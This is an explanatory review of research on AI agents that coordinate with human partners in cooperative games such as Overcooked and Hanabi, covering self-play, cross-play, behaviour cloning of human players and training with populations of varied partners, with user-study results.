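# Agents that model their human partners in cooperative games, and what their success says about mixed-motive settings

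## Why agents that play well with themselves can fail with people

Researchers in human-AI coordination study programs that share a task with a person. They mostly use games, because a game has fixed rules and a score. Many of these are common-payoff games (also called common-interest or fully cooperative games), in which every player receives the same reward, so no player has a reason to deceive or obstruct another. Even so, a program that reaches near-perfect scores with a copy of itself can stall, collide or misread signals when its partner is a person.

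One remedy is to give the program a model of its human partner, which may be a prediction of what the person will do or an estimate of what they want or believe. Engineers in human-robot interaction had planned around imperfect people for years before *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) took up the question for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error on a reward. Much of the work since then uses two games, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. In both, all players receive the same score. People who work together in ordinary life usually have interests that partly conflict, so it is unclear how far success in these games carries over to cooperation elsewhere.

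### Games, policies and partners

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two flatmates may both want a clean kitchen, but each would rather the other cleaned it.

An agent is a program that acts in a game. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action for every history of what the agent has observed and done. J(A, B) is the average total reward when policy A fills the first seat and policy B the second. In a common-payoff game, this number is the payoff to both players. A best response to B is a policy A that makes J(A, B) as large as possible, but it may do badly with a partner other than B.

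Self-play means training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. The learning process controls both seats and searches for the pair of policies with the highest joint reward. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, to see whether they can work together. Suppose one run produces policies A₁ and A₂ for the two seats and another run produces B₁ and B₂. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as the average over the two ways of mixing them:

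XP = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

Zero-shot coordination is working with a new partner without practice or prior agreement. Cross-play is an easy way to test it because it needs no human volunteers. A large gap between agents' average self-play and cross-play scores means that they depend on habits they formed with their training partners.

### When the other player makes a mistake

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, go and poker, all of them zero-sum games. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why the method suits such games. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they are interchangeable, so the payoffs stay the same even if the two players follow policies from different equilibria. Any equilibrium policy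 therefore guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. In a common-payoff game, a policy has no such guarantee because its value depends on what the teammates do.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, and then the human does.

In the zero-sum tree, the agent aims for a high number and the human for a low one. The agent assumes that the human will play perfectly, so it expects the human to answer a move to the left with the reply that is worst for the agent. It goes right instead, where the human's best reply would leave the agent with 3. The human mistakenly picks the other reply, and the agent receives 7.

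In the common-payoff tree, both players want a high payoff. The best outcome, worth 8, is on the left, so the agent goes left, expecting the human to choose the move that leads to it. The human errs again, and both players receive 1, the worst result in the tree.

Both times, the agent assumed that the human plays perfectly. That assumption is pessimistic when the human is an opponent, because any mistake helps the agent, but optimistic when the human is a teammate, because a mistake lowers the shared payoff. If the human picks the good reply with probability p, going left in the common-payoff tree is worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, on average. Suppose going right always yielded 4. Going left would then be better only if p were above 3/7, about 43%. An agent that has only played with a competent copy of itself acts as though p were 1. To do better, it needs an estimate of p for actual people,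 which a model of human play can supply.

### When nobody makes a mistake

Coordination can fail just as badly between two players who both play well. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must swerve left or right to avoid each other. Say that a pair scores 1 if both swerve to their own right, or both to their own left, and 0 if they crash. "Swerve right" and "swerve left" are conventions, meaning workable ways to coordinate that succeed only if both partners follow the same one. A self-play run will settle on one of them by chance, and the robot then scores 1 with its copy every time. A robot from an independent run is equally likely to have settled on either side, so the average score when the two are paired is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

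Knowledge of the partner would help, but more self-play would not, because the score in training is already perfect. If nine in ten people in a town stepped to the right, a robot that had watched them could swerve right and score 0.9. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if designers could accurately predict what people will do in any situation, zero-shot coordination with people would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. However, most work on predicting human decisions concerns very simple games.

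Hu and colleagues developed Other-Play, a training method that needs no human data. In their lever game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine because 1 is more than 0.9, but two strangers who each pick among the nine at random match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out without a prior agreement. Other-Play finds it by having each agent practise with partners whose interchangeable options are randomly relabelled, so that habits that depend on arbitrary labels no longer help.

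This works only if the partner reasons the same way. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent that learns a best response to a population of self-play agents would randomise over the nine levers, because none of those agents ever pulls the tenth. People may differ from both kinds of agent. When asked where to meet a friend lost in New York, they draw on shared knowledge of the city, which the abstract structure of a game doesn't supply.

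Self-play need not end in clashing conventions, either. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) study a game with three actions. The players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Ordinary self-play agents settle on the first or second action and average 0 with partners from other training runs, although the third action would have guaranteed 1. Forkel and colleagues added a large bonus during training for choosing actions more randomly (an entropy bonus), then had the agents play the most likely action afterwards. They prove, for policies stored as a table, that a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy. In Hanabi, a standard learning algorithm with a raised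 bonus came close to perfect cross-play. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree left the agents playing extremely poorly. Even when all runs agree, the agents' conventions may still differ from those people use.

A cross-play score could also make a method look better than it is, because researchers usually compare runs of the same code that differ only in the random numbers at the start. Wolski and colleagues checked this for Other-Play in Yokai. They trained 22 versions of the program with different technical settings and discarded the 11 that played badly even with themselves. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so the usual comparison barely inflated the score for this method in this game.

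### Overcooked

In the research version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the team tries to serve as many as it can in the time allowed (400 steps in the original experiments). At every step, each cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. Both cooks see the entire kitchen, so the main unknown is what the partner will do next.

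There are five standard kitchens, or layouts. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than others, and a good team divides the work accordingly. Coordination Ring is a loop in which both cooks must travel in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so one has to hand things to the other. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better by passing onions across a central counter than by carrying them around it.

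Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents fail with both simulated partners and real participants. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents had learned to use only the top pot. When a human filled the bottom one, the agent waited for soup from the top pot, where nobody was making any. In Coordination Ring, an agent usually expected players to move in one direction during a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. Some participants learned to work around such habits, which a partner in a game tree cannot do.

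Clashing conventions are only one cause of these failures. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separate three causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play: weak policies, incompatible conventions, and good policies that break down in situations that did not occur in training. They illustrate the third with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out the answer, whichever button Alice chose. Bobs trained in self-play still fail with new Alices, because they have learned what to do only for the bulbs their own Alice used.

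Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind by training ten agents with ordinary self-play and ten with self-play from unusual starting positions. For the second group, they recorded games between different agents and used every tenth moment as a starting position in later training games. Every agent trained only with a copy of itself. The table gives the average scores the researchers reported.

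| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two layouts, the gap between self-play and play with strangers was negligible. In the other three, practice in unfamiliar situations recovered most of the lost points, so much of the failure came from agents handling such situations badly. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. That seems right for Forced Coordination but less clearly so for Coordination Ring, where agents trained from varied starting positions scored 269 in self-play and still scored 71 points lower with strangers. The starting positions also came from games among the same ten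 agents that later served as test partners, so the experiment is better evidence of why agents fail with strangers than of how to prepare them for new partners.

A small gap between agents is also weak evidence that they will play well with people. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration, including some trained with a model of human play. Even in Cramped Room, leaving plates on several counters made the agents stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion.

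### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in every colour. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

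- Give a hint, by naming a colour or a number and pointing out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, draw a replacement and recover a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one needed for its colour it joins the stack, and completing a stack also returns a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

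The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, 25 at most. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but many researchers still count the cards on the stacks, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

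Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore also infer meaning from a partner's choice of hint. A person told only that a card is red will often play it, because they assume the partner had a reason for mentioning it.

Agents trained by self-play can develop private codes that other partners misread. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents this way, using one of the strongest methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 with one another. One agent used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The size of the drop depended a good deal on how the agents were trained. When training included a side task, predicting whether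 each card was playable, the average score between agents from different runs rose to 17.65, and the average with training partners barely changed.

### What an agent can model about its partner

"Modelling the partner" can mean at least four things. The simplest is a model of actions, which predicts how likely the person is to move left, wait or pick up an onion in a given state of the game. A network can learn this from recorded games without representing why people act as they do. A model of skill describes how fast and how reliably the partner plays. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program that had no model of skill. It computed the ideal joint plan at every step and did badly with a simulated human, largely because its plans relied on perfect movement from a partner who was much slower.

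A model of goals covers what the partner is trying to achieve at the moment. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best plan is for the human to fetch an onion while the agent serves the finished soup, but the human seems to be heading for a plate to serve the soup. An agent that recognises this goal can fetch the onion itself. A model of beliefs covers what the partner thinks is true, which in Hanabi includes which cards they think they are holding.

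Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and using them to predict what it will do. Models of goals and beliefs therefore qualify, but a table of action frequencies does not, however accurate its predictions, and neither does an estimate of someone's speed. A high team score doesn't show which kind of model an agent has, because predicting actions accurately enough may work just as well in a familiar kitchen.

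An agent that reasons about what its partner knows can still fail with an unfamiliar partner if it makes the wrong assumptions about how that partner plays. Bard and colleagues describe SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program that tracks what every player can know about the cards and assumes that everyone else follows SmartBot's own rules. It averages about 23 points in the two-player game when it plays with a copy of itself. With a partner who plays differently, it can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible value.

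## Training an agent against a learned model of human play

The most direct way to give an agent a model of its partner is to record people playing, train a network to imitate them and let the agent practise with that network. In the imitation step, called behaviour cloning, the network learns by supervised learning to predict the action a human took in each situation. An agent that trains or plans with a model of human behaviour is called human-aware. Carroll and colleagues trained a human-aware agent for each of the five Overcooked kitchens and compared it with agents that had never practised with a person or a model of one.

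### From recorded games to a practice partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded pairs of them cooking together in games of about 1,200 time steps. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. Each step recorded what both cooks did, so each kitchen's games supplied about 36,000 examples of human decisions.

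The researchers split each kitchen's games at random into two sets and trained separate networks on each. A network from one set, the clone, became the agent's practice partner, and one from the other became the human proxy, which stands in for people when researchers test an agent. Testing the agent with its own practice partner would have overstated its ability, because it could have learned that partner's quirks. The researchers picked the two networks by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the clone, since they expected real people to play better than imitations of them.

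Because there was so little data, these networks took 64 hand-picked numbers as input instead of the raw grid. The numbers described each situation through features such as the positions of the other cook, the nearest onion and the nearest pot at each stage of filling, all relative to the player. A network that has learned what people do when a pot two squares to the left needs one more onion can then do the same when the pot is elsewhere in the kitchen.

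The clones still sometimes got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other. A hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same position. In the first three kitchens, most of the clones scored about as well with a copy of themselves as an average person did. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored much worse.

The agent then trained with the clone as its partner. The clone no longer learns, so the agent can treat it as part of the kitchen, like a pot that takes 20 steps to cook. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy A that maximizes J(A, C), the score with the clone C. Such a policy is called a best response to the clone. The goal is a high J(A, H), the score with a real person H, which may be much lower than J(A, C) if C imitates H poorly.

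Agents trained with the clone from the start often failed to learn to cook, because a competent clone earns points by itself and the agent could leave all the work to it. In four kitchens, Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to games with the clone. In Cramped Room, the switch began after 500,000 training steps and was complete after 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this, because neither cook can earn anything there without the other.

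They also paired the clone itself with the proxy to test whether imitation alone was enough. Its scores tended to fall between those of the self-play agents and the human-aware agent. A clone copies people's mistakes along with their skills, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent to respond to both as usefully as possible. Agents trained with the proxy itself scored higher than the human-aware agent, and the gap measures how much the clone's inaccuracies lowered that agent's score.

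### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with the same partner, which was either the human-aware agent, a self-play agent, or an agent from population-based training. In population-based training, three agents practised with one another, and altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst.

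The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01, meaning that differences this large would arise less than one time in a hundred if the three agents were equally good. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than pairs of people had scored together.

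The researchers also reported their impressions of how the agents behaved. In Asymmetric Advantages, the human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation, while the self-play agent used only the top one. In Coordination Ring, the human-aware agent could both lead and follow. When carrying a plate to a finished soup, it took the shorter route even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

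The statistical result is less firm than it looks. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games after inspecting the recordings by hand. Some of these games were broken, but in many the participant didn't try to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With every game included, the comparison with the self-play agent just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06), while the comparison with the population-trained agent remained significant. The researchers report p < .01 for the overall test, but its F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to a p of about .018. The tests also use games rather than people as the unit of analysis, and games by the same person tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater. The study still supports a modest advantage for the human-aware agent.

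### Why the gain shrank with real people

The advantage had been much larger in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people closed part of the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same path to deliver a finished soup, even when someone was standing in it. Participants worked this out and moved aside, which the proxy could not do. Such adjustments help a rigid partner most, so they raised the self-play agents' scores more than the human-aware agent's. The human-aware agent could not take advantage of a partner's learning because the clone it trained with did not learn.

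*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a later Overcooked experiment in which participants with an AI partner made a growing share of the soup deliveries from one game to the next, while the team's score stayed level. If people adjust how they divide the work to suit whatever partner they get, the team score will understate the differences between agents.

The clone also resembled the proxy more closely than it resembled real people. Both were networks of the same design, with the same 64 inputs and the same rule for getting unstuck, and both had learned from the same pool of players. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones played badly, the human-aware agent had learned to expect a partner much weaker than the person it met. In one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, training went poorly and produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its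 partner. The training settings were also improved after the user study, and only the simulations were rerun, so the simulation and user-study results don't come from quite the same agents.

An inaccurate model of the partner did far more harm to a planning program. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner that searches for the best sequence of moves given its partner's policy, and ran it in two kitchens (the search would have taken too long in the others). It did well when it had the proxy's exact policy. When it planned with the clone's policy and then played with the proxy, it often earned little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made every player always choose its most likely action. If the planner steps aside to let its partner through, but the partner also steps aside and both then step back, they are where they started. Each then makes the same choice again,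 and the cycle can last until time runs out.

### Is it the human model or just the variety?

The reinforcement-learning agent had practised with a clone that acted partly at random, so it had often seen its partner make moves other than the most likely one. An agent that practises with a noisy partner sees more situations than one that practises with its own predictable copy. That variety may be why the method works, in which case any noisy partner would do, whether or not it resembled a person.

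Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents robust, yet agents trained that way failed with people in similar ways. And a planner can work out a move in any situation, but the one that assumed a perfect partner still did badly with the proxy. The planner argument is stronger, since it shows that coping with every situation isn't enough if the agent expects the wrong behaviour from its partner. The argument from population-based training is weak, because three agents of identical design that learn together may offer little variety. Carroll and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would have used a practice partner as random as the clone but with habits unlike a person's.

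They did say that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed testing this by training one agent on many different kitchens. Later work partly supports this. Gessler and colleagues' agents, which practised from varied starting positions without any human data, recovered most of the points they had been losing with unfamiliar agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group led by Jha ran essentially the proposed experiment and found that self-play across many kitchens can produce agents that work well with people. But Zhang and colleagues also found that, in a game where two players must meet at one of two goals, such agents earned only about half as much with new partners in new layouts as agents that had also practised with varied partners.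 Neither finding shows whether human data would have added anything, and Zhang and colleagues' own study with people did not include an agent that had trained with a clone.

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) provide more direct evidence that the quality of the human model matters. They compared agents trained with themselves, with ordinary clones, and with more competent clones, in tests with simulated humans. Agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than the self-play agents, and those trained with more competent clones did best. If a noisy partner were all an agent needed, the ordinary clones should have helped too. The result doesn't quite rule out this rival explanation, because a clone that can hardly cook may also keep the agent from ever reaching the later stages of a recipe. Most likely, variety accounts for part of the gain in the original study and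 resemblance to people for another part, in proportions that nobody has measured.

### Partners with preferences of their own

A single clone per kitchen also blurs the differences between people. Suppose half of the recorded players always fetched onions and the other half always fetched plates. A clone with no memory of its earlier moves would choose between the two jobs more or less at random each time, unlike any player in the data. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found signs of this in Carroll and colleagues' models. They measured what share of a team's onions and deliveries each player handled, and the clones covered only a narrow part of the human range.

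One answer is to train the agent with a population of simulated partners instead of one clone. Fictitious Co-Play, which does this without human data, later beat the cloned-human method in a study with people run by its creators. But the partners in such a population have usually all learned to maximise the game's score, and Yu and colleagues point out that people may want other things as well.

A kitchen called Distant Tomato was built to show the problem. A soup of three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, but the tomatoes are further away. A soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. All the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the agent that trained with them. When a partner starts to fill a pot with tomatoes, the agent adds an onion and ruins the soup.

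Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives simulated partners wishes that the score does not contain. A partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of events:

hidden reward = w₁ × (onions put in a pot) + w₂ × (tomatoes put in a pot) + w₃ × (soups delivered) + …

The program draws the weights at random from a short list of values. A partner with a weight of −10 for onions and +10 for tomatoes will cook tomato soup, while one with −10 for deliveries will leave the serving to its teammate. Each partner learns to maximise its hidden reward alongside a teammate who maximises the ordinary score. The two players therefore have different payoffs during training, although players of the finished game share one score.

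Yu and colleagues generated 36 such partners for each kitchen and kept the 18 that differed most in how often each event occurred in their games. They then added 18 partners of the usual score-maximising kind. The final agent practised with this mixed group of 36, trying to earn as many ordinary points as possible with each partner. It remembers the game so far, so it can use a partner's first few moves to predict what that partner is likely to do next. A larger population did not help by itself. When the researchers kept all 36 generated partners, including near-duplicates, the agent's score with the human proxy in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to about 84.

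They also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a sensible choice. This is reassuring in principle, but the proof doesn't cover people who adapt during the game, and it doesn't guarantee that random weights on a handful of events will produce the preferences real players have.

The new agent earned 278 points in Distant Tomato with a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, while agents trained with one of three other kinds of population earned between 16 and 23. The results with people were less one-sided. Sixty volunteers, 12 per kitchen, played freely with four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games for the highest score they could get. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had disliked having little to do when their partners were very fast.

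Participants ranked the new agent first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where it came second. It also scored highest in the more complicated kitchens. In Counter Circuit, people averaged about 157 points with it and 136 with the next best agent, a difference of roughly one soup per game. In Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes, they averaged 383 with it and at most 324 with the others. But in Distant Tomato, the kitchen designed to show the benefit, they averaged 319 with the new agent and between 322 and 336 with the others. These differences are small compared with the spread between games, so the four agents were about equal there. Onion soup is the better strategy in that kitchen, so people trying to score highly have good reason to go along with a partner that cooks it.

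The new agent did behave differently in Distant Tomato. It added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot about 1.4 times on average, which the other agents never did, and it spoiled fewer soups. Yu and colleagues regard people's own judgements as the main measure because a partner who helps you cook what you like may not raise the score at all. None of the agents in their study had trained with a clone, so the results don't show whether invented preferences are better than recorded human play.

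### Many partners from a few games

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did make that comparison between human data and simulated partners, and also introduced a way to combine the two. In its generative partner model, an encoder reads a recorded game and compresses a player's style into 16 numbers, called z. A decoder then predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training rewards the model for accurate predictions and penalises it when the styles stray too far from a standard bell-shaped distribution. This penalty means that a z drawn at random from the distribution will usually describe a plausible player, sometimes one who combines habits from several recorded players.

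The agent then practises with a new partner in every game. Training searches for the policy A that maximises the average of J(A, P(z)) over randomly drawn styles, where P(z) is the partner that the decoder produces from style z. A partner keeps its z for the whole game, so it behaves like one consistent person, whereas a clone may switch between the habits of many people.

The recorded games can come from people or from simulated partners. Liang and colleagues first trained the model on 100,000 games between simulated partners, which are easy to produce. They then adjusted it with a small number of human games, estimated the average style of the people in them, and sampled practice partners with styles close to that average. The agent therefore practises mostly with partners that play like people, while the simulated games supply the basic skills.

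Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new, harder version of it called Multi-strategy Counter, which has both onions and tomatoes. The table gives the average team scores for five of the agents. The simulated population came from a method that rewards variety among the partners.

| What the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
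|---|---|---|
| One clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human play | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Simulated population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| The same model, steered towards human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The steered model scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues reported that it beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in the table give leads of about 20% and 9%. In Multi-strategy Counter, the harder kitchen, the plain clone came second, eight points behind, and chance could easily explain that difference (p = .43). Carroll and colleagues' five-year-old method therefore did about as well there as anything in the study, and better than all three of the simulated populations that the researchers tried. In Counter Circuit, the clone scored far below the best of those populations, slightly below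 the second and far above the third. This fits Carroll and colleagues' finding that Counter Circuit was one of the kitchens where cloning worked badly.

The generative model helped little when trained on human data alone, raising the score by six points in one kitchen and lowering it by eight in the other. Steering the model trained on simulated play towards human play added about ten points in Counter Circuit and five in Multi-strategy Counter, but judging by the standard errors, only the ten-point gain clearly exceeds the noise. The model also depends on its training data. One simulated population never learned to use tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter, and neither did the generative model trained on its games. The agent that practised with that model averaged 35 points.

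### Choices in building the human model

These studies suggest roughly how much human data a builder needs. Between 12 and 17 long games were enough for a passable clone in kitchens where people play in similar ways, but too few in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In an early experiment, Liang and colleagues used only 11 human games from Multi-strategy Counter. Their agent averaged 34 points with people when they adjusted the whole generative model to the data, and 104 when they adjusted only the decoder. The fully adjusted model had probably memorised the games, and a stronger penalty on unusual styles later fixed most of the problem.

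The choice of which games to record also matters. Two people who cook together never meet the situations that an agent creates, so the clone has to extrapolate what a person would do in them. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it trains the agent to score more points by steering towards situations in which the clone is unrealistically helpful. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people with the current version of the agent, retraining the clone on those games and repeating. This would be slower and more expensive than recording once.

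The builder must also decide how to describe the game to the model. Hand-picked features let the model learn from less data, but the builder has to choose them again for every new game. Hidden-Utility Self-Play avoids human data but needs a hand-written list of events. Yang and colleagues avoided such features by training a network through self-play across many kitchens and using it as the starting point for cloning. An untrained network begins by acting almost at random, so it uses much of the human data to learn the basics of cooking. People are usually closer to playing well than to playing at random, so a network that can already cook needs the data only to learn how people fall short of good play. Clones trained this way were much more competent and also worked in kitchens for which the researchers had no human games. Hanabi researchers have made clones more competent with human-regularised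 search, which looks ahead for better moves while staying close to human play.

A poor human model can be worse than none, as the common-payoff game tree from the previous section shows. Going left was worth 1 + 7p, where p is the chance that the human picks the good reply, and going right was worth 4. If people pick the good reply nine times in ten, an agent that assumes they always do goes left and averages 7.3. An agent whose clone picks it only three times in ten expects 3.1 from going left, so it goes right and gets 4. This kind of error is likely because clones tend to play worse than the people they copy.

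Before training, a builder can check whether the clone scores about as well as people do and predicts their moves in games it hasn't seen. Carroll and colleagues' clones predicted participants' actions far better than the self-play agents did, which is a good sign but no guarantee. Their planner still got stuck, even though the clone it relied on was probably closer to the proxy used in testing than to any real person.

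## Training with varied partners and kitchens instead of human data

Recording people is slow, and an agent that practises with a poor clone of a human player can perform worse than one trained without a clone. The alternative is to train the agent without human data, using so many kinds of simulated partner that a person is unlikely to do anything unfamiliar. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried a simple version of this, called Fictitious Co-Play, in Overcooked.

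### Fictitious Co-Play

Training takes two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn by self-play, without ever meeting one another. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values. The program saves copies of each agent, called checkpoints, as it learns and keeps three: the untrained network, the version that earns closest to half of the final score, and the finished agent. This produces 96 partners.

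In the second stage, a new agent plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the 96. It learns a policy A that maximises its average score with them:

(1/96) × [ J(A, P₁) + J(A, P₂) + … + J(A, P₉₆) ]

Partners trained from different seeds learn different conventions. In Coordination Ring, one may settle on moving clockwise and another on moving anticlockwise, so the new agent has to cope with both. Using checkpoints from each partner's training adds different levels of skill without extra training, because every agent passes through these stages anyway. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them. In population play, by contrast, 32 agents learn together by playing with one another, which encourages them all to play the same way.

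Training with past checkpoints of the partners raised scores substantially. With the human proxy, an agent trained with the full method delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with finished partners. The difference was larger with an untrained partner, at 8.6 soups against 1.0. Giving the partners different network designs helped only when there were no past checkpoints, in which case it raised the score with the proxy from 4.7 to 7.0.

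Dropping the past checkpoints also cut the number of partners from 96 to 32, but that reduction alone can't explain the lower score. An agent that practised with only 12 partners of mixed skill, three checkpoints from each of four seeds, still delivered 8.4 soups, more than the agent that practised with 32 experts. An agent that has worked only with experts has rarely had to finish a job that someone else left half done, though half-trained networks may not make the same mistakes as human beginners. Adding seeds to the mixed-skill group raised the score until there were about 32 seeds, and 128 seeds did hardly any better (10.8).

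Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with changing partners, and earned ten cents for every soup. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with the human-aware, population-play or self-play agents (p < .001 for each), and in every kitchen they did at least about as well as the others. People also preferred it to each of the other agents, though its lead over the human-aware agent was only just significant (p = .047). Teams with the human-aware and population-play agents delivered about the same number of soups, but people clearly preferred the human-aware agent (p = .003). Training with a clone seems to have given the human-aware agent qualities that people liked but that didn't increase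 the number of soups delivered.

The recordings suggest why Fictitious Co-Play did well. In kitchens with two pots, people used their more-used pot about 57% of the time, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent did so about 56% of the time. The other agents mostly stuck to one pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also spent more of the game moving than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because people blocked its way less often.

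The human-aware agent in this study was a re-creation of Carroll and colleagues' original. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, far fewer than Carroll and colleagues had, and trained the clone on half of that data. They report that their clones performed about as well as the earlier ones, but more data might have narrowed the gap. Liang and colleagues' results in one of their two kitchens also showed that varied partners are not always better than human data. Still, an agent trained without any human data outdid one that had practised with a model of people, so a model of human play can't be the only source of the gains in the earlier work.

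### Does such an agent model its partner after all?

The Fictitious Co-Play agent is trained without human data, but it may still form an estimate of its current partner. A best response to many partners usually has to treat them differently, which requires telling them apart.

Suppose the robots that must swerve to the same side train with partners of two kinds, half who always swerve right and half who always swerve left, and each pair meets ten times. A robot without memory matches its partner half the time and averages 5 points. A robot with memory can guess at the first meeting and then copy its partner, averaging 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points. Training for the highest average score will therefore favour a robot that identifies its partner, even though the designer never specified that behaviour.

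With less predictable partners, the best policy weighs the evidence. Let h be the history of the game so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is number i is

P(i | h) ∝ P(i) × P(h | i)

where P(i) is how common that partner was in training and P(h | i) is how likely its moves would have been if it were number i. The best action is the one with the highest expected score after averaging over the partners with these weights. Suppose one type of robot swerves right nine times in ten and the other type one time in ten. After a single swerve to the right, the chance that the partner is the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that it will swerve right again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network doesn't have to perform this calculation. It only has to act roughly as it would if it had, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent has what it needs for that, since its network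 includes a memory of earlier moments in the game.

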